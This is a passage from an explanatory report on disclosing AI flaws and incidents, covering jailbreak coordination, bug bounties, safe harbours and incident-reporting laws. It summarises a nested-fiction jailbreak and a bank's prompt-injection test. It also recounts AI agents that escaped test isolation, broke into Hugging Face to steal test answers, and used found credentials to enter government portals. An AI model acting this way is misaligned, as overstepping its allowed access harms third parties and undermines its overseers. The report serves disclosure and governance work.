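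The method comes from software security. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws between finders and companies since 1988. Its *CVD Guide* says most finders and makers of conventional software have settled into "a reasonable rhythm" of allowing some time for a fix before publication. It also says that many disputes about disclosure have no single right answer.

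### Why AI flaws fit the process badly

The same attack can work on many companies' AI models, whereas an ordinary bug usually affects one product. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on several services. The first, which placed one fictional scenario inside another, affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the second affected seven.

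CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. According to the note, various companies had altered their services and provided statements, but the public record contains a statement only from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek replied that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protection. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, but also names it among the affected services. A company can normally tell whether a software flaw affects it by checking which version of the code it runs. That is harder with a jailbreak, because it may work on some attempts and not others, and companies disagree about whether it counts as a vulnerability. The note also gives no success rates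 from before and after the changes, so readers can't tell how much the changes helped.

A complete fix may not exist. Retraining the model may stop only some wordings of the attack, as the bank's first filter did. The bank and the developer therefore need to agree on what counts as a fix before they tie a publication date to one. A reasonable test would be the attack's success rate on reworded files that neither side used to build the fix.

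A weakness can also return in a new version of the model, since retraining for one purpose can undo an earlier repair. The developer should keep the test file and run it on every new version. Because the bank switched off automatic updates, the developer's repair won't reach the assistant until the bank moves to a newer model, and the bank then has to repeat its own tests.

### The FLARE-AI study

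A finder who wants to notify several organisations has to fill in several different forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels before building their FLARE-AI form. Four belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three to security coordinators including CERT/CC, four to databases of AI flaws and incidents, and one to Mozilla's bug bounty for AI. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and 9 people from AI developers.

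| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of the form | 7 to 53 fields |
| Lets the reporter stay anonymous | 3 of 12 |
| Allows public disclosure | 9 of 12 |
| Coordinates with other organisations | 8 of 12 |
| Asks whether the flaw is already public | 2 of 12 |

Many of the AI researchers the team consulted didn't know that these channels existed, or which one suited a given flaw. Even fewer had heard of the coordinators. Developers accept reports only about their own systems, so several researchers who had found flaws in more than one company's model asked the team where to send them. They often had to report the flaws to several places, each with its own form.

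The count of eight channels that coordinate is probably too high. It includes three of the developers' forms, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

The FLARE-AI form accepts any kind of flaw and starts with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve sexual images of children? The answers determine which later questions appear, so somebody reporting an accident, for example, doesn't have to describe an attacker.

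The finder can then download the finished report and send it privately, or have the software send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. It produces the report in a standard format that the recipients' own software can read. By default it stores nothing centrally, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for thieves to target. For the bank, one submission could reach both developers and CERT/CC.

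Nobody yet knows whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it, but a delivered report can go unread. Small developers may struggle to connect their systems to the form, and it doesn't produce reports in the format any particular regulator requires. The experts came mostly from North America and Europe.

### What developers accept in 2026

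Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but most exclude jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36 per cent had no reporting channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws. Where policies did mention them, unauthorised access to data was in scope in 9 of 9, prompt injection in 10 of 14 and jailbreaks in 3 of 11. The counts are small, and the data end in August 2025. Still, companies appear more willing to accept reports of flaws that let one person harm another than of flaws that only change what a user reads, so the bank's address finding is more likely than most to be accepted.

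OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It covers attacks in which somebody else's text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided that the attack works at least half the time. If the bank's developer applied that limit, the bank's finding would qualify if the bank counted the runs in which the assistant fetched the record (11 of 20, or 55 per cent), but not if it counted those in which the address appeared (7 of 20, or 35 per cent). With only 20 runs, the true rate for fetching the record could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 74 per cent, so the bank should run more before relying on that figure. A strict limit keeps a developer from spending time on flukes, but it could also exclude an attack that works one time in three and costs nothing to repeat.

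OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks. They are mainly interested in universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI (2026) made its biological programme permanent in July and doubled the reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also focuses on biological threats. Anthropic has since opened a programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper describe its terms.

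| Programme | Reward | What the tester may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, biological | Up to $35,000 | The programme's existence and the tester's own part in it. Even a fixed jailbreak stays secret unless Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | None | The findings, once the tester has agreed the timing with Anthropic. The tester may also tell other developers |

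As of May 2026, Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted steps for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

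### The argument over confidentiality

Developers have several reasons for keeping control of disclosure. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon could help a murderer if it became public before the developer fixed it. Piao and colleagues quote Google as explaining that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it "may be completely infeasible". Other companies said they couldn't reproduce such failures consistently, or that the model was behaving as expected. There is also some reason to keep an attack secret after it has been fixed, since it may still work on a competitor's model.

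But that last point is also a reason to tell the competitor. Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that the biological programmes' agreements leave it unclear whether a tester may tell a competitor, and that they keep governments and the public from learning how serious the problem is. The developer itself grades the report, often by a rubric the tester can't see, and has a commercial reason to grade it low. A tester who rejects these terms might post the jailbreak on social media instead. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also dispute that repairs are hopeless, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

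They propose that agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Testers could also notify governments and other affected developers. That seems a better balance, because it keeps the dangerous material confidential without hiding that the weakness existed. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form on which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats, so their claim that testers outside the bounties have no safe route for these jailbreaks is too strong.

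The bank should report to the security contact named in its supply contract rather than through a bounty program that requires confidentiality. The reward would matter little to a bank, and the confidentiality agreement might stop it from warning the second developer. The bank's lawyer should also check whether the supply contract already restricts what the bank can say about the model.

### Legal protection for good-faith testers

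Outside testers often have to break a developer's terms of use to show that a safeguard fails, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In the United States, they worry mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the first law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, testing whether a chatbot discriminates may not count as "security" work.

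In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems from the second law, section 1201, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that the office did not consider jailbreak prompts, prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban or getting round rate limits to be violations of section 1201 on their own. Testers can cite this reasoning if a company threatens them, but it is weaker than an exemption and doesn't affect other laws. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* schedules public comments until March 2027, so any new exemption would come after that.

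Companies can protect outside testers with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18 per cent of those that did not. However, a clause that covers software bugs may not cover jailbreaks.

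On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt voluntarily. It covers tests of how an AI system behaves, including attempts to bypass its safety measures, while an older HackerOne safe harbour covers conventional security research. Companies that adopt the AI safe harbour also promise to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them over authorised work. But a company's promises can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

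The main dispute is over who decides what counts as good faith. Anthropic's policies leave this to Anthropic's "sole determination". A developer can reasonably say that an honest tester's prompts may look exactly like a criminal's, and that a criminal who gets caught will claim to be a researcher. HackerOne replies that a company shouldn't decide alone, and that both sides should use established research practice to settle disagreements. HackerOne sells services to both sides and benefits from more testing, but its objection is sound, because a tester can't rely on a promise if the company can later decide that it never applied.

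### When a tester may publish without permission

In its policies, Anthropic asks outsiders not to disclose a flaw until the company gives written notice or confirmation, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. But under terms like these, a developer could delay publication indefinitely by never replying.

Software security often handles this with an embargo that expires. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a coordinator for several large software projects writes that they keep flaws private for at most 90 days. Even that limit is under strain, because they receive so many reports that their processes are "bursting at the seams". When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it may publish sooner if the details are already known or if defenders need them during an attack, and later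 if a repair is unusually hard to distribute.

Testers want a deadline because it gives a developer a reason to act. Developers can object that a date makes less sense when no complete fix is coming, since publishing a working jailbreak on day 90 would help attackers and leave defenders with nothing to install. The bank can avoid most of this conflict by setting a deadline for describing the weakness, but not for releasing the file that exploits it. Other companies could then restrict their own look-up tools even if the model never improves. Ninety days from the bank's notice is 20 January 2027, so the notice could end like this:

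> We plan to publish a description of this weakness, without the test file, on 20 January 2027. If you need longer, please tell us why by 6 January and suggest another date. We will publish sooner if we learn that criminals are using the attack.

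## Telling governments and people harmed during a test

An incident is an event that harms someone or affects a system outside the test. The bank's testers achieved nine of their goals in October and harmed nobody, because the assistant ran in a copy of the bank's systems with invented customers. The bank has no incident to report, though a regulator might want to see the test results.

The duty to report an incident is separate from the duty to hand over test results, though people often confuse them. Results are usually due at a known time, such as a model's release, so a company can plan for them. An incident comes without warning and may have to be reported within days or hours. Whether one occurs has little to do with the product's test scores. Testers may find fifty dangerous failures without causing an incident, or find none and still cause one if their software sends fake dispute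 letters to real traders.

Governments and people harmed during a test also need different information. An official who supervises AI companies may want the whole test report. The administrator of a website that an AI agent has just broken into doesn't need a table of success rates, but does need to know that same day which server to check.

### What each law requires

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the US government the results of their red-team safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No federal law now clearly requires companies to report an AI agent's escape from a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems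 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed their own laws.

| Law and duty | Who must report | What | To whom, and by when | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, test results (Articles 53 and 55, Annex XI) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing | The EU's AI Office, on request | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
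| EU AI Act, incidents (Article 55) | The same developers | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | As above |
| EU code of practice, test results | Developers that have signed its safety chapter | A report on the model's risks and safeguards, with evaluation results | The AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the EU market | August 2025 |
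| EU code of practice, incidents | The same signatories | A first report, regular updates and a final report | The AI Office, first within 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 days (serious cybersecurity breach), 10 days (death) or 15 days (other serious harm) | August 2025 |
| California SB 53, test results | Large developers of frontier models | Summaries of how the company assessed catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | January 2026 |
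| California SB 53, incidents | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The same office within 15 days, or an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, incidents | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents as in California | The state, within 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, incidents | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents as in California | The state, within 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

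The code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act. The code also sets specific time limits for "without undue delay", which the Act leaves undefined. Companies sometimes hesitate to report for fear of admitting fault. The European Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

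All the incident reports in the table go to governments. A developer could file its report with the AI Office on time and never tell the owner of a website its agent had broken into. Privacy law sometimes requires developers to notify those harmed, but only if personal data is involved.

The deadlines also start when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so they may never start for a company that doesn't check its old test runs.

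### What applies to the bank

These laws apply to companies that train very large models. California's law, for instance, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bank bought its model, so the bank has none of the duties in the table.

The EU Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. An assistant that reads out balances and opens disputes is probably not high-risk, but it would be if it helped decide who gets a loan, because the Act lists creditworthiness checks as high-risk. The bank's lawyer should look at this again before the product owner adds such a feature.

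Ordinary banking and privacy rules matter more to the bank. They apply whether or not an AI model caused the incident.

| Rule | Where | First notice |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | EU | To the financial supervisor within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | EU, with a close equivalent in the UK | To the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. To the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
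| Federal incident rule for banks | US | To the bank's federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident has seriously disrupted its services or probably will |

If the live assistant showed one customer's address to another, the disclosure probably wouldn't count as a major disruption under the EU or US banking rules, but it could easily require a notice under the GDPR. The bank would also have to warn a customer who was hiding from someone violent. The October disclosures didn't trigger any of these duties because customer B does not exist.

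DORA also requires some EU banks, chosen by their supervisors, to let skilled testers attack their live systems, and then to give the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. A regional bank may not be among them, but its supervisor can usually ask for a test report anyway, so the bank should write the report expecting the supervisor to read it.

Before testing starts, the lawyer should list the rules that apply and the name and telephone number of the contact for each. A deadline of 4 or 24 hours leaves little time to work out which agency to call.

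### AI agents that broke into real systems

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how this happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it switched off the filters that normally block them. It put the agents in an environment without internet access, but they found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get out, and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

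This led OpenAI to review its old training and test runs, where it found more break-ins. In June it had asked an internal model how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model couldn't find the figure, so it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's models had also accessed or tried to access restricted material at three other agencies. At one of them, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used login details embedded in a public crime map. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

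Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in Australia's parliament in November, show how long news of OpenAI's Medicare breach took to reach the right people. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
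| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public a few days later. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) includes the complaint that OpenAI waited "nearly three months", counted from the break-in. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the incident and another four to report it. Better monitoring could have helped OpenAI notice sooner, and a phone call at that point could have avoided the four-week delay.

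OpenAI emailed the address that Services Australia provides for security tip-offs from the public, though Fischer and Presta criticise the company for writing to a general public inbox. An outside researcher who had found the same flaw would have been right to use that address, but it was a poor choice for a company whose own model had broken into a government server. The email, about a "security vulnerability", joined a queue that staff checked once a day, although the agency also had a security centre that works around the clock. The government was responsible for part of the delay, because its staff took days to pass the news up.

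OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its internal investigation before sharing what it knew. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes Kwon as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", though Anthropic had found no such break-ins in Australia and so had not faced that decision there.

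In May, the outside evaluator Irregular ran a hacking exercise in which Google's Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and that Irregular had left internet access open by mistake. Gemini got into three real companies' systems, guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

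Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins nearly two months later, on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with its testing partner on changes. In her statement, Adkins did not explain why Google took so long to tell the public. The delay matters less if the three companies were told promptly, but she did not say when her team contacted them.

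In all three cases, somebody other than the developer told the public first. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, organisations that AI agents had broken into and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Some developers have been more open than these cases suggest. Anthropic published a detailed report on break-ins by its own models, and OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack.

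### Whether the developers had to report

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories, and three require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. A break-in at a technology company that injures nobody can only fall into the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena check the Hugging Face attack against each part of that category.

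| Requirement | Did the Hugging Face attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Perhaps. The agents escaped and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may just have used every method available |
| This happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour | Arguably. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but did not design the test to produce a real attack |
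| The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Doubtful. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

An incident has to meet all three requirements, and California officials said this one fell below the threshold. Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody can tell whether a model was being deceptive without the kind of information an incident report is supposed to provide. They wrote in July, when the public knew little about the attack, but the definition still has this problem.

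The EU's threshold is also unclear. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly fit any of these. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report this attack, though developers may not have to report later ones.

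OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company did not file a formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about that later incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers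 from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI rules.

Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation, but a request for information is an earlier step. The office may face a legal fight if it goes further. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

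A bank writing its own rules can avoid these arguments with a much simpler trigger for reporting, one that doesn't require testers to decide whether a model was being deceptive. For example, it can require them to call the head of engineering and the chief risk officer if anything in the test affects a real person or a system that is not on the agreed list.

### An early notice or a complete one

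Companies have understandable reasons for waiting until they know everything before reporting an incident. The first account is often wrong, and correcting it in public is embarrassing. Answering a regulator's questions takes engineers away from containing the damage. A company may also worry that a hasty statement will be used against it in a lawsuit, or that criminals will learn of a flaw before it is fixed.

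But a delay can seriously harm the people affected. OpenAI's agent had found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. For the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, the company knew about this weakness but the server's owner did not, and anyone else could have found and used it. Waiting also makes an incident harder to investigate, because many organisations delete their server logs after a few weeks or months.

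OpenAI's account was still incomplete after the wait. Its email said its review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. By late September, Stanciuc was reporting that the model had taken login credentials. If the agency's staff had trusted the email, they might have left stolen passwords in use. OpenAI also hadn't identified or informed everyone by 10 September. It told the crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September.

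Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, finds the delay in reporting more worrying than the break-in. That seems right in this case, because the data was not especially sensitive, and a company that takes a month to report a minor incident might take as long to report a serious one.

Limiting what a notice contains and who gets it would address most of the reasons for waiting. A two-sentence warning by telephone takes one person ten minutes, and a private call to a server's owner doesn't alert criminals. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with repairs, the law could require only a simple notice at first and a thorough report later. The EU's code of practice and DORA already work this way, with a short first report, updates and a final report.

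The public can usually wait longer to be told than the people harmed. If Google had called the three companies the day after it heard from Irregular and published its account in September, it could reasonably have defended that timing. The order should change if the company can't identify everyone affected, or if those people need to protect themselves and only a public warning would reach them.

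### What the first notice should contain

The recipient of a first notice must be able to act on it without knowing anything about the test. Most of the questions Arnold and Llerena want companies to answer, such as what incentives the agents had and how hard it was to escape the isolation, can wait for the full report.

| Question | First notice, within a day | Full report, weeks later |
|---|---|---|
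| What happened? | One or two sentences, with times and the accounts or servers involved | The whole sequence, with logs |
| Is it over? | Yes, no or unknown, and what the company has switched off | How the company detected and stopped it, and how long each took |
| What did the system reach? | What the company has confirmed, and separately what nobody has checked | Every file, record and credential, with corrections to earlier notices |
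| What should the recipient do? | The most urgent steps, such as changing passwords and keeping logs | Longer-term repairs |
| Why did it happen? | Nothing, unless the company knows | The system's instructions and incentives, how well the company had isolated it, and any earlier warnings |
| Will it happen again? | Whether testing has stopped | The conditions for restarting, and the doubts that remain |

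The row on what the system reached needs the most care. "We found no evidence of access to credentials" may be true because somebody searched thoroughly or because nobody has looked yet. If nobody has looked, writing "We have not yet checked whether it read any passwords" lets the recipient know to change them.

At the bank, an incident could arise in much the same way as Google's. Suppose that the copy of the bank's systems had still been connected to the live payments network, and that the testers' invented trader had the same name as a real one. On 14 October, a hidden instruction gets the assistant to open a false dispute, which holds up a payment to the real trader. The bank should telephone the trader that day and follow up with something like this:

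> During a security test this morning, our AI assistant wrongly opened a dispute against your business. One payment to you has been on hold since 10.15. We have stopped the test and expect to release the money by 5 pm. We have not yet checked whether the assistant opened other disputes or read your account details. Please tell us about any payment since 5 October that has not arrived, and keep a record of any costs this causes you. Our head of payments is handling this, and their direct number is below. We will call you again by noon tomorrow, even if we have nothing new to report.

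The notice leaves out prompt injection, the model's name and the bank's success rates, because none of these would help a trader who is waiting for money. It only implies an apology, so a manager should make a proper one by telephone. The same facts, plus the technical details, would go to the bank's supervisor if its rules require a report. The supplier of the payments network should also be told, because the test reached its system without permission.

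The bank should also agree with its testers on who will contact anyone harmed, because otherwise each may assume that the other has done it. A contract can name one party to do this and require the other to pass on what it knows within an hour. In Google's case, according to Sabin's source, the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

### The House of Commons report and the objections

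The UK has no law that specifically governs the safety of the most capable AI models. In a September 2026 letter, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Another Commons committee was fairly clear that they were not adequate.

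The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and makes recommendations on each. Two of the gaps match the two duties in this section. The committee wants developers to produce evidence of safety before they release a model and wants incident reporting to be mandatory. It points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will see new models before release or hear about incidents. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

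The committee calls the first gap "safety-proof evidence", but tests can't prove a model safe, because a clean result can't rule out rare disasters. A law would work better if it required developers to submit their evidence, state its limits, and specify the conditions under which they would withdraw the model. The evidence would also achieve little if nobody could act on it, and the committee lists the lack of a power to halt a release as a separate gap.

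The main objections to mandatory incident reporting concern cost, confidentiality and incentives. Companies already complain that terms in the EU's definition are vague, and a company that can't tell what counts as an incident may report everything to be safe. An agency with a small staff could then miss the serious cases. Reports can also contain trade secrets or details of unrepaired flaws. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider reporting, accept much of this. They propose setting clear confidentiality rules, letting agencies refine the definition as they learn, and using periodic reports for non-urgent events. They also warn that reports are of little use if they stay inside a state agency that lacks the authority or expertise to respond.

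The objection about incentives is harder to answer. If companies must report only what they discover, they can avoid reporting by not looking. OpenAI found the Australian break-ins by going back through what it described as billions of runs, and then faced a parliamentary inquiry. A competitor that never searched its records would have avoided that scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for assessments, so that a company can't escape a report by doing less work. They also suggest letting companies submit some information in anonymous or combined form.

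Voluntary reporting has the same weakness, since companies that disclose more also attract more scrutiny. A legal duty at least applies to less cooperative companies too. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now supports mandatory reporting of breaches, and the company has promised to set up a group of outside experts to propose better reporting rules there before the end of the year. A law could also require companies to keep records of their agents' activity and search them at set intervals. It would then apply to the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in as well as the four weeks after.

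## What to publish and what to withhold

The engineers repairing the bank's assistant need the file that made it reveal an address. Customers don't need it, and somebody could use a published copy against another company's assistant. Researchers call true information that could help a person do harm an information hazard, and most adversarial testing reports contain some. But if the bank publishes nothing, customers have no evidence beyond its own claim that the assistant is safe.

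In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED, the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators be as open as possible by default and match what they disclose to how much harm the system could do. It distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the results, but nothing that would help someone carry out an attack. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers and system owners may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

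### What each audience should see

The guidance's three audiences fit the ten parts of the bank's report fairly well, although the guidance doesn't go through a report part by part. The bank is the system's owner here. The model's developer gets only the findings that concern the model. The trusted body could be the bank's supervisor or an independent reviewer.

| Part | Public | Trusted body | System's owner |
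|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | One plain page | The full summary, and a list of what the public page omits | The full summary |
| Scope | The product, the test dates, and what the testers attacked and left out | Exact versions, filters and tools | The same, plus the system instructions |
| Method | Who tested, for how long, in which languages, and whom they imitated | The testers' instructions and the rules for judging success | Every prompt, except any kept back for later tests |
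| Results | Counts of attempts and goals, with the uncertainty | Counts for every goal | All transcripts and logs |
| Findings | What went wrong and whom it could hurt | Each finding, with transcripts to read under supervision | Each finding, with the test files |
| Severity | The grade and the reason for it in plain words | The choices behind the grade | The same |
| Fixes | What has changed, and what is still open | Retest results, with reworded attacks listed separately | The same, plus the attacks that still work |
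| Limits | In full | In full | In full |
| Conflicts of interest | In full | In full | In full |
| Distribution list | The kinds of organisation that received the report | Names | Names, and who has which version |

Publishing the limits of the testing in full carries a small risk. If the bank announces that nobody tested the assistant in Polish, a criminal may try an attack in Polish. But a criminal can try that in a minute without the report, while Polish-speaking customers have no other way to learn that the assistant wasn't tested in their language. If disclosing this seems dangerous, the bank should test in Polish before it launches the assistant.

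### Three kinds of material to hold back

**Attack wording.** The Canadian institute warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public step-by-step instructions for attacking the tested models. It advises evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from the details they release, which is harder than deleting the prompts. A reader could learn most of the bank's attack from the title of its finding, "Hidden text in an uploaded document makes the assistant show another customer's address". Once the look-up tool refuses such requests, attackers can't use the title against the bank's customers, but they could still use it against customers of other companies that use the model. The bank therefore waits for the publication date it proposed to the developer before describing the method, and never publishes the file.

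Some tests contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons or attacking computers. ISED recommends sharing these only with vetted people who need them for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else can learn how the testers built and checked the questions, and perhaps see a few invented examples. The same care should apply to a model's answers. An answer can be more dangerous than the prompt that produced it, because someone who copies a published answer doesn't need to get past any safeguards.

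**Test items that could end up in training data.** Developers train models on huge amounts of public text. If that text includes a test, the next model may do well because it has seen the questions. Evaluators sometimes add a "canary string", a unique marker that helps people detect whether a test has leaked into training data. But keeping public material out of training data is difficult, so the Canadian institute recommends keeping part of each test private.

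The private part also helps show whether a model has learned the published attacks. Suppose the bank randomly splits its attacks into two halves and publishes one. A year later, a new model resists 95 per cent of the published attacks and 80 per cent of the private ones. If the samples are large enough, the model most likely learned the published attacks. This check can fail if a developer uses the published attacks to generate many similar ones for training, because the model may then do better on the private half too. The institute therefore thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, though they still disagree about how much.

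Training a model on published attacks makes it better at resisting them, but a later test that reuses those attacks will overestimate how well the model resists ones it hasn't seen. The same is true of attacks the bank sends privately to the developer, so the bank should keep a few of the reworded files to itself for testing the repair.

### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

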